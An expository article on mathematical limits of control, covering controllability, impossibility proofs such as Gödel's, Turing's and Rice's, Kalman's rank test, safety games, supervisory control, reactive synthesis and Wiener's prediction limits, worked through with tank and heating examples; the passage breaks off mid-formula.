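# Formal limits of control: can it be proved that a goal cannot be controlled?

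## What it means to prove that a goal cannot be controlled

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to make a system behave in a desired way by acting on it. Most of its theorems give a rule for acting on a system, such as a power network or an aircraft, and a proof that the rule works. A smaller group shows that no rule will succeed for a certain system and a certain aim. Mathematicians prove these negative theorems by reasoning about the system, without trying the rules one at a time. Mathematical logic and the theory of computation have similar-looking limits, most notably Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931 and the unsolvability of the halting problem, which grew out of Alan Turing's 1936 paper. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), by Brcic and Yampolskiy, lists about forty results of both sorts that bear on AI, some proved and some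 only conjectured. Others have gone further and concluded from such results that nobody will be able to control advanced AI. Whether that conclusion follows depends on exactly what the theorems establish, which in turn depends on what "control" means in them.

### Plant, controller and goal

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that much of the writing on AI "loss of control" never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a set of desired states of the world. They made the definition broad so that it would cover a school teacher or a political party as well as a petrochemical works. The theorems showing that a goal cannot be controlled use a narrower definition, in which the goal is already set and the only question is whether anything can achieve it.

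In engineering, the plant is the system to be controlled. The controller is the person, circuit or program that chooses actions on the plant to bring about the goal. A disturbance is an influence on the plant that the controller does not choose. An observation is information about the plant that reaches the controller before it acts. A closed-loop controller acts on observations, while an open-loop controller acts without them. The goal is a set of states that the plant should reach or stay within, or sometimes a set of whole histories ("the pump never runs for more than an hour at a stretch"). The system boundary fixes what counts as plant, controller and environment, and which signals pass between them.

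A small water tank is a simple example. Its level is a whole number from 0 to 4, and levels 1, 2 and 3 are safe. At each step the controller reads the level and chooses a whole number of units to drain, up to the drain's capacity. Then 0, 1 or 2 units flow in, an amount the controller cannot predict. The new level is the old level, minus the drain, plus the inflow, except that it never falls below 0 or rises above 4. The goal is to start at a safe level and stay safe forever. Some controller achieves this if the drain's capacity is 2, but none does if it is 1.

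The inlet is outside the controller's control only because of where the boundary is drawn. If the controller had a valve on the inlet, the inflow would no longer be a disturbance, because the controller could shut the valve, drain nothing, and keep the level constant. An impossibility proof therefore always concerns a plant with a particular boundary, and no theorem applies until someone has drawn that boundary. Drawing it is trivial for a tank but may be the hardest part for institutions. Chin and colleagues point out that the field of mathematics can pursue goals although nobody can say exactly whether its retired or administrative members still belong to it.

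### Controllability and its quantifiers

A goal is controllable if there is a controller of the allowed kind such that, for every allowed disturbance, the goal holds. Saoud and Arcak (2023), in *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems*, give the standard formal version for goals of staying within a set. They write the plant's rule as

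x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k)),

where x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) the controller's action and d(k) the disturbance. For the tank, leaving aside the cut-off at the top and bottom, f is simply x − u + d. A set K of acceptable states is a "robust controlled invariant" if

there is a controller κ such that, for every starting state in K, every disturbance sequence and every step k, the state x(k) lies in K.

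The definition covers an endless future, but Saoud and Arcak state an equivalent condition that involves only a single step. For each state in K, there must be some action that keeps the plant in K at the next step, whatever allowed disturbance occurs. If that holds, the controller can choose such an action at every step and so keep the plant in K forever.

The set K need not contain every safe state, because controllability concerns whether the system can stay safe, not only whether it is safe now. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) gives the example of a moving robot that is still some distance from an obstacle but is going too fast, or pointing the wrong way, to avoid a collision. Similarly, a tank with a drain of capacity 1 is safe when the water is at level 3, but an inflow of 2 will raise the water to 4 whatever the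 controller does.

A goal is controllable only if the controller can achieve it for every inflow sequence. A single sequence that defeats the controller makes the goal uncontrollable, even if that sequence would occur only once in a million years. This standard is stricter than "reliably" in Chin and colleagues' definition, which a machine can meet by working 95% of the time if 95% was the target. A plant can therefore have a good record in practice even when a worst-case theorem proves that its goal is uncontrollable.

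The order of the quantifiers matters as much. "There is an action that works for every disturbance" describes a controller that must choose its action before the disturbance arrives. "For every disturbance there is an action that works" describes one that sees the disturbance first. *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Liu, Anevlavis and colleagues, 2021) defines both and notes that success in the first case guarantees success in the second, but not the reverse. Suppose the goal were to hold the tank at exactly level 2, with a drain of capacity 2. Whether this is possible depends on what information crosses the boundary to the controller. A controller that sees the inflow in advance drains the same amount and succeeds. One that does not see it has to pick a single amount for three possible inflows, and at least two of them will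 move the level away from 2.

To prove that a goal cannot be controlled, one must show that for every controller, some starting state and disturbance sequence together break the goal. This can be done without inspecting controllers. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) includes the result that, from any state outside the largest set in which a controller can keep a plant safe, disturbances can force the plant into an unsafe state within a finite number of steps. One can think of the disturbance as an opponent in a game, and of the impossibility proof as that opponent's winning strategy.

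Saoud and Arcak note that if a controller can keep the plant in a set, it can still do so with additional actions or fewer disturbances. An impossibility proof therefore also covers every controller with fewer actions and every environment with more disturbances. It does not extend to a controller with one more action, as the tank with the larger drain illustrates.

### Gödel, Turing and Rice

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a machine can check whether a given text is a proof. A formal system is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its negation in it. According to the theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, every consistent formal system in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language contains statements that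 one can neither prove nor refute in the system.

Gödel's method also produces an example. From a description of the system F one can mechanically construct a sentence G for which F yields a proof of the following equivalence: G holds if and only if G has no proof in F. Suppose now that G had a proof in F. Then F would also yield a proof that G has a proof, and from this, by the equivalence, a proof of not-G. So F would be inconsistent. (That not-G has no proof either takes a slightly stronger assumption about F, which Rosser's more elaborate sentence avoids.)

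Panu Raatikainen's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the theorem concerns derivability in one particular system F and does not, as is commonly misunderstood, reveal truths that nobody can ever prove. Another system can settle any statement that F leaves open, if only by taking the statement as an axiom. Nor does the theorem apply to every mathematical theory. The arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and so is the elementary theory of the real numbers, for which Alfred Tarski also found a decision procedure. If a plant's rule is a polynomial in real numbers and the goal consists of polynomial inequalities, the one-step condition for staying within that goal is a sentence of Tarski's theory, so an algorithm can always settle it, at least in principle.

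The halting problem is to determine whether an arbitrary program, run on an arbitrary input, will eventually stop or run for ever. It is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm gives the correct answer in every case. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) give the usual proof in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*

1. Suppose that somebody has written a program H that takes any program p and any input x, always finishes, and answers correctly whether p halts on x.
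2. The text of a program is a piece of data like any other, so one can use it as an input, even to the same program.
3. Write a new program q with H as a subroutine. On receiving the text of a program p, q first uses H to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own text. If the answer is yes, q goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, q stops at once.
4. Run q on the text of q. If it halts, then H's answer was no, so H was wrong. If it loops for ever, then H's answer was yes, and H was wrong again.
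5. Apart from the supposition in step 1, everything here is ordinary programming. So H cannot exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because it uses the diagonal of a table. The table lists all programs down the side and the same programs, as inputs, along the top, and each cell records whether the program halts or loops on that input. On each input, q does the opposite of the diagonal entry for that input. Its row therefore differs from every row in the table, which is a contradiction because q is a program and must have a row.

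Strachey (1965), in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, gave the argument as a routine of a few lines that loops if a supposed halting test returns "true" for the routine itself. He recalled that Turing had told him a proof in a railway carriage in 1953, which he soon forgot. Hamkins and Nenu explain that Turing's 1936 paper does not contain the argument in this form. Turing proved that related problems are undecidable, such as whether a program will ever print a given symbol. The halting version appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. The result itself is beyond doubt. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, led a theorem-proving program through a proof and had it check the steps.

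Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost everything one might want to know about what a program does. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what the program computes, not on how it is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) states it for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a program. The theorem applies to whether a program ever outputs the number 7, but not to whether its text is longer than a hundred lines. The proof shows that anyone who could decide such a property could also decide halting.

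### Two ways to resemble Gödel's theorem

Logicians distinguish the object level, which is what happens inside a system, from the meta-level, which consists of claims about the system as a whole. For example, the claim that F is incomplete is a meta-level claim about the derivations in F, which are at the object level. Similarly, "no controller with a drain of capacity 1 can keep this tank safe" is a meta-level claim about the tank's levels, drains and inflows. A meta-level proof establishes something about what a system can do, using a theory that describes the system from outside. All proofs that a goal is uncontrollable are meta-level proofs, and in that respect they resemble Gödel's theorem.

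"Outside" describes the theory's standpoint, not the prover's location. If the tank's controller were a computer, it could run the same calculation about the tank and itself and reach the same result.

The other resemblance is in the method. Gödel's sentence G and the program q are both constructed by applying something to its own description, and both proofs depend on this step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the popular gloss, on which G "says of itself" that it is unprovable, suggests too much, because the construction only makes G equivalent to the statement that G is unprovable and does not give the two the same meaning. It is still fair to call the technique self-reference.

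A meta-level proof does not need self-reference. Nothing in the tank contains a description of the tank, the inflow does not depend on any prediction of the controller, and the argument is arithmetic on five levels. Brcic and Yampolskiy's classification reflects this difference between proofs with and without self-reference. They place the uncontrollability of dynamical systems, the law of requisite variety (on how many distinct responses a regulator needs) and the information-theoretic limits on control under a heading about indistinguishability and loss of information. They place Gödel's, Turing's and Rice's theorems under "deduction", where most proofs combine the diagonal argument with the liar paradox.

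Adding axioms does not remove Gödel's limit. If the unprovable sentence is added to the axioms, the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own, as long as it is consistent and a machine can still recognise its axioms. The halting argument likewise defeats any candidate for H, even one designed with the argument in mind. A bigger drain, however, would remove the limit on the tank. So a proof "from outside, as in Gödel" is no reason to think a control limit would survive more resources.

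### No controller, no algorithm, no proof

People who cite these theorems draw at least three conclusions that are easy to confuse: that no controller exists (non-existence), that no algorithm can decide in general whether one exists (undecidability), and that a controller exists but its success cannot be proved in a given theory (unprovability).

Non-existence is a fact about one plant with one boundary and one goal. The tank with a drain of capacity 1 is an example.

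Undecidability is a property of a family of plants. For example, a tank with the same drain of capacity 1 can have its inlet connected to a computer that runs some program p. The inlet admits one unit of water per step while p is running and two units per step after p halts. If p never halts, a controller that drains one unit per step keeps the level constant. If p halts, the level then rises by at least one unit per step and reaches 4 within three steps. The goal is therefore controllable exactly when p runs for ever. An algorithm that could determine, for every p, whether the corresponding tank has a successful controller would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

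These tanks may still be safe, and we can sometimes find out whether a particular one has a controller. If p is an obvious endless loop, for example, anyone can see that the tank has one. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, notes more generally that a single yes-or-no question can never be undecidable in this sense. Either a short program that always answers yes or one that always answers no gives the correct answer, even if nobody knows which. It is therefore a mistake to call the control of one specific machine "undecidable", unless the speaker means something else by the word.

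Poonen distinguishes this meaning of "undecidable" from an older one, in which a single statement is undecidable if a given set of axioms yields neither a proof nor a refutation of it. "Independent" is a clearer term for the older meaning, which is the one that leads to unprovability. Poonen's example can be adapted to the tank. Assume that ZFC, the standard axiom system of set theory, which more than suffices for ordinary mathematics, is consistent and that its theorems about integers are true. Then one could in principle write down a polynomial equation for which ZFC can prove neither that an integer solution exists nor that none exists. The equation in fact has no solution, because if it had one, substituting the numbers and calculating would prove that it did. Now let p be a program that tries all combinations of integers in turn and halts if it finds a solution. Because p never halts,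 the controller that drains one unit per step keeps the tank safe for ever, but ZFC cannot prove this.

Unprovability is relative to a theory. Someone who accepts the assumption about ZFC can accept the argument above that the controller succeeds, but that argument cannot be carried out in ZFC because ZFC does not prove the assumption. Not every independent statement comes from an artificial construction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Reuben Goodstein's 1944 theorem that certain sequences of whole numbers always end at 0. Goodstein proved it using methods stronger than Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that it has no proof in Peano arithmetic.

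Poonen gives a short argument connecting undecidability to unprovability. It concerns an undecidable family of questions and a theory that can express each question, proves no wrong answers, and has axioms that a program can list. If the theory settled every question, a program could decide the family by generating the theory's theorems until the answer appeared. The theory therefore leaves infinitely many questions open, because an algorithm could handle finitely many exceptions as special cases. For the tanks with a computer at the inlet, any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove that p halts whenever it does, by verifying a record of its run up to that point. So such a theory can leave open only cases in which p never halts, and in all of them a controller that drains one unit per step keeps the tank safe.

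## Tests that show a goal is out of a controller's reach

For many kinds of system, an engineer can calculate whether a goal is controllable. The engineer describes the plant, the available actions and the possible disturbances, then runs a procedure that always finishes and produces either a controller or a proof that none exists. The classic example is a test for linear systems that goes back to Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960.

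### Kalman's rank test

In a linear system, each state variable at the next step is a weighted sum of the current state variables and the controller's inputs. In matrix notation,

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k),

where the state x(k) is now a list of n numbers, and A and B are fixed tables of weights. Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, called a state controllable if some sequence of inputs brings it to zero in a finite time, and called the plant completely controllable if this holds for every state. Zero stands for whatever condition the engineer wants. The definition includes no disturbances and sets no limit on the size of the inputs.

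In the notation now usual, the test is to write the columns B, AB, A²B, ..., A^(n−1)B side by side as one matrix. If the rank of this matrix is n, meaning that n of its columns are linearly independent, the plant is completely controllable. If the rank is lower, it is not. (Kalman assumed that A is invertible. Under that assumption, a controller that can bring every state to zero can also bring any state to any other.)

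The test works because of how an input spreads through the plant. An input u(0) first changes the state by Bu(0). This change becomes ABu(0) one step later and A²Bu(0) the step after that. After k steps, the inputs have together added a weighted sum of the columns B, AB, ..., A^(k−1)B to the state, with weights the controller chose. If n of the columns are independent, the controller can produce any state by choosing suitable weights. If fewer are independent, the inputs cannot move the state in some directions, and waiting does not help. Kalman showed, for a plant with one input, that once a column depends on the earlier ones, all later columns do too, so no new direction can appear after the nth. With fewer than n independent columns, some weighted sum of the state variables is unaffected by any input, and its future values depend only on the starting state.

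Two rooms with one heater make a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ be the temperatures of the rooms, in degrees above the temperature outdoors, and put the heater in room 1. Suppose that the door between the rooms is shut and insulated, and that each room keeps 80% of its excess warmth from one hour to the next:

x₁(k+1) = 0.8x₁(k) + u(k)
x₂(k+1) = 0.8x₂(k)

Here B is (1, 0) and AB is (0.8, 0). AB is a multiple of B, so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2. No input affects the temperature of room 2.

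Now open the door, so that each room keeps 70% of its warmth, passes 10% to the other room and loses 20% outdoors:

x₁(k+1) = 0.7x₁(k) + 0.1x₂(k) + u(k)
x₂(k+1) = 0.1x₁(k) + 0.7x₂(k)

B is still (1, 0), but AB is now (0.7, 0.1). The rank is 2, so a controller can bring the rooms from any pair of temperatures to any other in two hours. For instance, to bring both from 0 to 5 degrees, it warms room 1 by 50 degrees in the first hour and cools it by 30 degrees in the second. Room 1 ends at 35 − 30 = 5 degrees, and room 2 has received a tenth of 50, which is 5. The "heater" must therefore be able to both heat and cool by any amount.

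Kalman gave a less obvious example of failure, in which one input feeds two identical units in parallel. In the house, this would be a single duct that warms both rooms while the door is shut. However the duct divides the heat, AB is 0.8 times B, so the rank is 1. If it divides the heat equally, the temperature difference between the rooms shrinks by a fifth every hour, and the controller cannot change that. But if the rooms lose heat at different rates, the rank is 2 and one duct can steer both temperatures. Kalman pointed out that the failure is easy to miss. An engineer who looked only at the sum of the two outputs would see it respond normally to the input, because the uncontrollable part cancels out of the usual formula relating the sum to the input.

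Nonlinear systems have no equally complete test. *Kalman's controllability rank condition* (Sontag, 1991) surveys generalisations that test for accessibility, a weaker property than controllability. Roughly, a plant is accessible if the states it can reach fill a region rather than all lying on a thinner surface. A boat with no reverse gear on a canal with no current is accessible, although it can never return to where it started.

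### Reaching a state and holding it

A controller may be able to reach a state but not stay there. With the door open, the controller can bring both rooms to 5 degrees. An hour later room 2 will be at 0.1 × 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 4 degrees, whatever the heater does, because its heat takes an hour to get through the door. Room 2 stays at a constant temperature only if the warmth it receives, 0.1x₁, equals the warmth it loses, 0.3x₂, so room 1 must be three times as far above the outdoor temperature as room 2. The controller can hold the pair (15, 5) forever but can only pass through (5, 5). The rank test does not distinguish between these two states.

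A controller also needs information about the plant's state. Kalman called a plant completely observable if measurements over a finite time determine its whole state, and the test for this mirrors the one for controllability. If the measurement is Cx, the rows C, CA, ..., CA^(n−1) must have rank n. With a thermometer only in room 1, C is (1, 0). While the door is shut, CA is (0.8, 0), the rank is 1, and no series of readings gives any information about room 2. With the door open, CA is (0.7, 0.1), and anyone who knows the heat input can work out the temperature of room 2 from two successive readings. Kalman proved that interchanging inputs and outputs and reversing time turns one problem exactly into the other. Gilbert (1963) explained that, in practice, a system that fails the observability test can behave in ways that its outputs do not show.

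### Working backwards from the safe states

When the goal is to stay within a set, a different procedure is needed, which also accounts for disturbances. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) treated the disturbances as the moves of an adversary, "Nature", who knows what the controller has just done. They worked backwards from the final time, computing for each earlier time the states from which the controller can guarantee success.

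In *Infinite Time Reachability* (1972), Bertsekas removed the final time and asked when a controller can keep a plant's state within a set forever.

1. Start with the set of all safe states.
2. Delete every state from which each available action lets some disturbance take the plant out of the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 with the smaller set, until a pass deletes nothing.

The remaining states form the largest set in which a controller can keep the plant. To keep it there, the controller chooses, in each state, an action that kept that state from being deleted. If no states remain, every controller fails from every starting state.

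When the number of states is finite, the procedure must end, because every pass except the last deletes at least one state. According to *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers* (2019), its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph of states and moves, and the resulting controller needs no memory, because it can choose each move from the current state alone. The deletions also prove that the goal is out of reach from the deleted states. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) sorts these losing states into layers: from a state in layer i, the opponent can force the plant into a bad state within i moves. A state's layer is, in effect, the number of the pass that deletes it.

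The tank from the previous section, with safe levels 1, 2 and 3 and an inflow of 0, 1 or 2 units, shows the whole procedure. If the controller must choose the drain before it sees the inflow, the possible levels at the next step are:

| Level now | Drain 0 | Drain 1 | Drain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 or 3 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3 or 4 | 1, 2 or 3 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 | 1, 2 or 3 |

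Suppose the drain has capacity 1, so the last column is unavailable. The first pass deletes level 3, because the water can rise to 4 whether the controller drains 0 or 1. It keeps levels 1 and 2, because draining 0 at level 1, or 1 at level 2, keeps the water between 1 and 3. But both of these actions can lead to level 3, which is no longer in the set. The other actions also fail, because draining 1 at level 1 can empty the tank and draining 0 at level 2 can fill it. The second pass therefore deletes levels 1 and 2, which leaves the set empty.

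This also gives the disturbance a winning strategy. At levels 2 and 3, it lets in 2 units. At level 1, it lets in 2 units if the controller drained nothing, and none if the controller drained 1. From any starting level, the tank then leaves the safe range within two steps, whatever the controller does.

If the drain has capacity 2, the last column becomes available, which keeps level 3 from being deleted. A controller that always drains one unit less than the current level brings the water to 1 plus the inflow, so the next level is 1, 2 or 3. The first pass therefore deletes nothing, so every safe level is controllable.

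Better information cannot make up for the weaker drain. Suppose the controller sees each inflow before choosing the drain. The deletion rule then removes a state if, for some inflow, the controller has no response that leads to a remaining state. An inflow of 2 still takes level 3 to level 4, so the first pass deletes level 3. The second pass deletes level 2, because the same inflow takes it to level 3 at best. Level 1 survives the second pass because the controller can answer an inflow of 2 by draining 1 and moving to level 2, but the third pass deletes it because level 2 is gone. Seeing the inflow gains the controller one extra step. Even complete knowledge of future inflows would not be enough, because a steady inflow of 2 raises the level by at least one unit at every step.

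With infinitely many states, the procedure may never finish, and a controller may be able to last for any given time but not for ever. Suppose a controller must begin by choosing a whole number, which then falls by 1 at each step, and the plant fails when it reaches 0. The controller can last any given number of steps by choosing a large enough number, but the plant always fails eventually. The procedure deletes the state "1 left", then "2 left", and so on, but no finite number of passes deletes the starting state. Bertsekas found a similar example in which the plant's state is a single real number. *Minkowski games* (2016) shows that if the controller has only finitely many actions to choose from, being able to last for any given time does mean it can last for ever, since the states that no pass deletes are then exactly the controllable ones. Finding them may still take infinitely many passes.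 *Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2024) deals with games in which simple repetition never ends and a shortcut is needed. For some classes of system, no algorithm can settle every case.

### Supervisors that can only forbid

It is often natural to describe a factory or a computer network by the order of its events, such as a machine starting, a part becoming ready or a message getting lost. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) sets out a theory of control for such systems. The controller, called the supervisor, watches the events and can prevent some of them, which are called controllable. It cannot prevent the others, such as breakdowns, and it cannot make any event happen.

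Let L be the set of all event sequences that the plant can produce, and let K be the set that the engineer wants to permit. K should include the beginning of every sequence in it, since the plant cannot get to the end without passing through the beginning. K is controllable if

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K,

where KΣᵤ is the set of sequences made by adding one uncontrollable event to a sequence in K. In words, if a permitted sequence has occurred and an uncontrollable event can follow, the result must be permitted too. Ramadge and Wonham's theorem is that, for a non-empty K of this kind, a supervisor can make the plant's possible behaviour exactly K if and only if K is controllable. The condition is necessary because a supervisor that permits a sequence must accept whatever uncontrollable events come next. It is sufficient because, where it holds, the supervisor only ever has to prevent controllable events.

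In one of their examples, two factory machines put parts into a buffer. The supervisor can stop a machine from starting but not from finishing. Suppose the buffer has one free slot and both machines are working. The buffer hasn't overflowed yet, but it will if both machines finish. The rule "never overfill the buffer" is therefore not controllable as it stands. The supervisor can prevent the overflow by letting a machine start only if there are more free slots than machines already working.

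A K that fails the test may thus contain a smaller set that passes. Ramadge and Wonham proved that a largest such set always exists and gave an algorithm for finding it when the plant and the specification have finitely many states. Like the procedure for the tank, the algorithm repeatedly removes behaviour from which uncontrollable events can lead outside the remaining set. If the resulting set is empty, no supervisor can keep the plant within K.

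When a supervisor observes only some of the events, K must meet a further condition. The supervisor has to respond in the same way to any two sequences it cannot tell apart, so K must not require it to permit an event after one of them and prevent the same event after the other. Ramadge and Wonham call this condition observability, by analogy with Kalman's term. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) gives the standard result that a suitable supervisor exists if and only if the specification is both controllable and observable. With this added condition, a specification that fails may not contain a single largest part that passes, so the best achievable substitute is much harder to find.

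The size of the plant is the main obstacle in practice. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, note that ten machines with five states each have about ten million joint states. They knew of only a few realistic industrial uses, including a canal lock at Tilburg in the Netherlands and an MRI scanner's patient support, whose model had more than six billion states.

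### Specifications that no program can meet

Computer scientists developed a similar theory for reactive synthesis, in which a tool tries to construct a program from a specification of how the program should respond to its inputs. An engineer writes the specification, usually in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually". The environment and the program take turns forever, with the environment choosing the inputs and the program choosing the outputs. A specification is realizable if some strategy for the program satisfies it against every sequence of inputs.

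*Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (2021) defines a strategy as a function from the inputs so far to the next output. A proof that a specification is unrealizable therefore applies to every program, including programs that learn from experience, and also to functions that no program can compute.

*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) includes a simple unrealizable specification. The program must eventually grant every request, but it may give a grant only when an access signal is on, and the environment controls the signal. The environment wins by making a request and leaving the signal off. This winning strategy, called a counterstrategy, proves that no program can meet the specification. In games like this between a program and its environment, one side always has a winning strategy,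 so a tool that finds that the program has none can produce one for the environment.

Unlike in the tank example, there is no moment at which the program has failed, because a grant could still come later. So the proof has to consider the whole infinite future. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) notes that if safety requirements alone decide the outcome, the winner can win in a finite number of steps.

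A correct certificate can still be of little help to an engineer. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a project to generate the control program for a toy forklift from a specification in GR(1), a class for which synthesis is comparatively fast. After one change the specification became unrealizable, and the tool produced a counterstrategy with 3,735 states. The code for exploring it interactively was too large to compile, and an attempt to print it with extra detail ran out of memory. The developers had to follow it by hand through the tool's text output, where they noticed that the environment acknowledged a lifting movement twice in a row. *Spectra* (2019) presents a specification language and tools that can produce a more compact form of the counterstrategy, as well as a small set of conflicting requirements in which dropping any one removes the conflict.

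### What can reverse the result

All these tests apply to a model, and small changes to the model can change the result. In the two-room house, letting the controller open the door moves the door across the system boundary and brings room 2 within reach of the same heater.

The available actions matter as much. Kalman's test assumes inputs of any size, and he noted that limiting them can shrink the set of controllable states. For example, a plant with one state variable that doubles at every step and an input that can add or subtract at most 1 passes the rank test. But from a state of 2, the lowest states the controller can reach are 3, then 5, then 9. Timing can also matter. Kalman's example is a plant with two undamped oscillations, one twice as fast as the other. If the controller can change its input only once per period of the slower oscillation, the effect of each constant input cancels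 out before the next change, and the plant becomes uncontrollable. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) instead expands the available actions, letting the supervisor make certain events happen as well as prevent them. A different condition then replaces controllability, because the supervisor can sometimes forestall an event it cannot forbid.

Changing the disturbances can also reverse the result. If the tank's inflow is never more than 1, the weaker drain is enough. If the inflow can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, no drain is large enough for a controller that must choose before seeing the inflow, because any choice leaves four possible levels and only three levels are safe. A controller that sees the inflow first succeeds with a drain of capacity 3 by draining exactly what comes in. Ashby's law, in the next section, covers how many responses a controller needs.

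Engineers use this dependence to repair unrealizable specifications. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) presents a method that examines the counterstrategy and adds an assumption about the environment that rules out that counterstrategy. In the example with the access signal, assuming that the signal always comes on again eventually would make the specification realizable, but it would not change how the actual signal behaves. If the signal stays off, the program still meets its specification even though the request goes unanswered.

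The rank test is also sensitive to the accuracy of the model. If the door lets through 0.1% of the warmth instead of 10%, the rank is still 2, but the controller would first have to heat room 1 by 5,000 degrees to raise room 2 by 5 degrees in two hours. A measurement error too small to matter in practice could determine whether the model has rank 1 or rank 2.

A model that overstates disturbances can make a controllable goal look uncontrollable. Cautious engineers allow for more disturbances than they expect, because a proof of success still holds if the real plant has fewer than the model, but a proof of impossibility may not. Suppose the tank's drain has a capacity of 2 units and its inlet pipe can never deliver more than 2, but an engineer allows for an inflow of 3 to be safe. The calculation will correctly show that no controller can keep the modelled tank safe without seeing the inflow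 in advance, even though the real tank would always stay safe.

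## Wiener and Ashby on prediction, delay and variety

The tests in the previous section allow a disturbance to do anything within fixed limits. Someone with records of past disturbances usually also knows which sequences are common and which are rare. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out during the Second World War how much a controller can gain from such knowledge. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) named a new field after the Greek word for a steersman. He treated control and communication as one subject because both depend on messages, which he defined as sequences of measurable events in time.

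### A floor under prediction error

During the war, Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. Aeroplanes had become so fast compared with the shells that a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to design a device that would compute this position from the plane's path so far. Their first designs could predict a smooth path as accurately as they liked, but the better a design did this, the more easily small irregularities in the path made it oscillate. The best compromise depended on the statistics of the paths. Once they assumed those statistics, they could write a formula for any predictor's mean square error and use calculus to find the predictor that minimized it. Engineers now call this predictor, and its counterpart for removing noise from a signal, the Wiener filter.

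A simplified example shows why predicting a plane's path from its past leaves an error that no computer can remove, however fast it is. Suppose radar measures the plane's sideways deviation from a straight course once a second. Each second, half of the deviation remains and a random shift adds to it. The shifts average zero, have a root mean square of 10 metres, and are independent of everything before them. The best prediction for one second ahead is half the current deviation. Its root-mean-square error is 10 metres, because the past contains no information about the next shift. For two seconds ahead, the best prediction is a quarter of the current deviation. The error is the second shift plus half of the first, so its mean square is 100 + 25 = 125 and its root mean square is about 11.2 metres. Far ahead, the best prediction is the straight course itself, with a root-mean-square error of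 about 11.5 metres.

The floor also limits control. If an autopilot's corrections take two seconds to have an effect, the plane's root-mean-square deviation is at least 11.2 metres, because the unpredictable part of the motion always occurs before any correction for it can act.

The general proof is short. A linear predictor multiplies past observations by fixed weights and adds the results. Let x be the quantity to predict and p* the best linear prediction of it. The error x − p* has no correlation with any past observation, because otherwise adding a small multiple of that observation to the prediction would reduce the error. It follows that for any other linear prediction p,

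mean of (x − p)² = mean of (x − p*)² + mean of (p* − p)².

The last term cannot be negative, so p never does better than p*. If the random influences are not normally distributed, a nonlinear predictor may do better. Wiener later worked on such predictors.

The theorem assumes a source with known, unchanging statistics. A predictor with another source of information, such as the pilot's radio messages, could get below the floor. A pilot who reacts to the gunfire might make the old statistics useless. Wiener thought that a pilot who could manoeuvre as freely and cleverly as a good poker player would be very hard to hit. Prediction was worth attempting because real pilots had less freedom. A sudden turn at high speed could make them faint or break up the plane, the controls took time to act, and people under stress tend to do what they have practised.

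### Corrections that arrive late

Wiener described feedback as using the difference between the desired motion and the actual motion as a new input to reduce that difference. His example was a ship's steering engine, which keeps admitting steam until the tiller reaches the position set by the wheel, whatever the load on the rudder. But if the correction is too abrupt and arrives late, the rudder overshoots. The next correction makes it overshoot further the other way, until the mechanism breaks down. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients had the same trouble. He immediately said that some did. In purpose tremor, which often goes with injury to the cerebellum, a patient who reaches for a pencil overshoots and begins to swing uncontrollably.

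Suppose a ship is one degree off course, and every minute the helmsman turns it back by the full deviation. If he uses the current deviation, the ship is on course after a minute. If he uses a reading that is a minute old, the deviation in successive minutes is 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0, and so on forever. Any stronger correction makes the swings grow. But if he corrects only a quarter of the old reading each time, the deviation dies away without any swing. The delay makes large corrections harmful, but the helmsman can still bring the ship back on course.

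Patience works here because the ship's deviation does not grow by itself. In an unstable plant it does. If an error x grows in proportion to its own size, at rate a, then after a delay the original error x₀ has become

x₀ × e^(a × delay)

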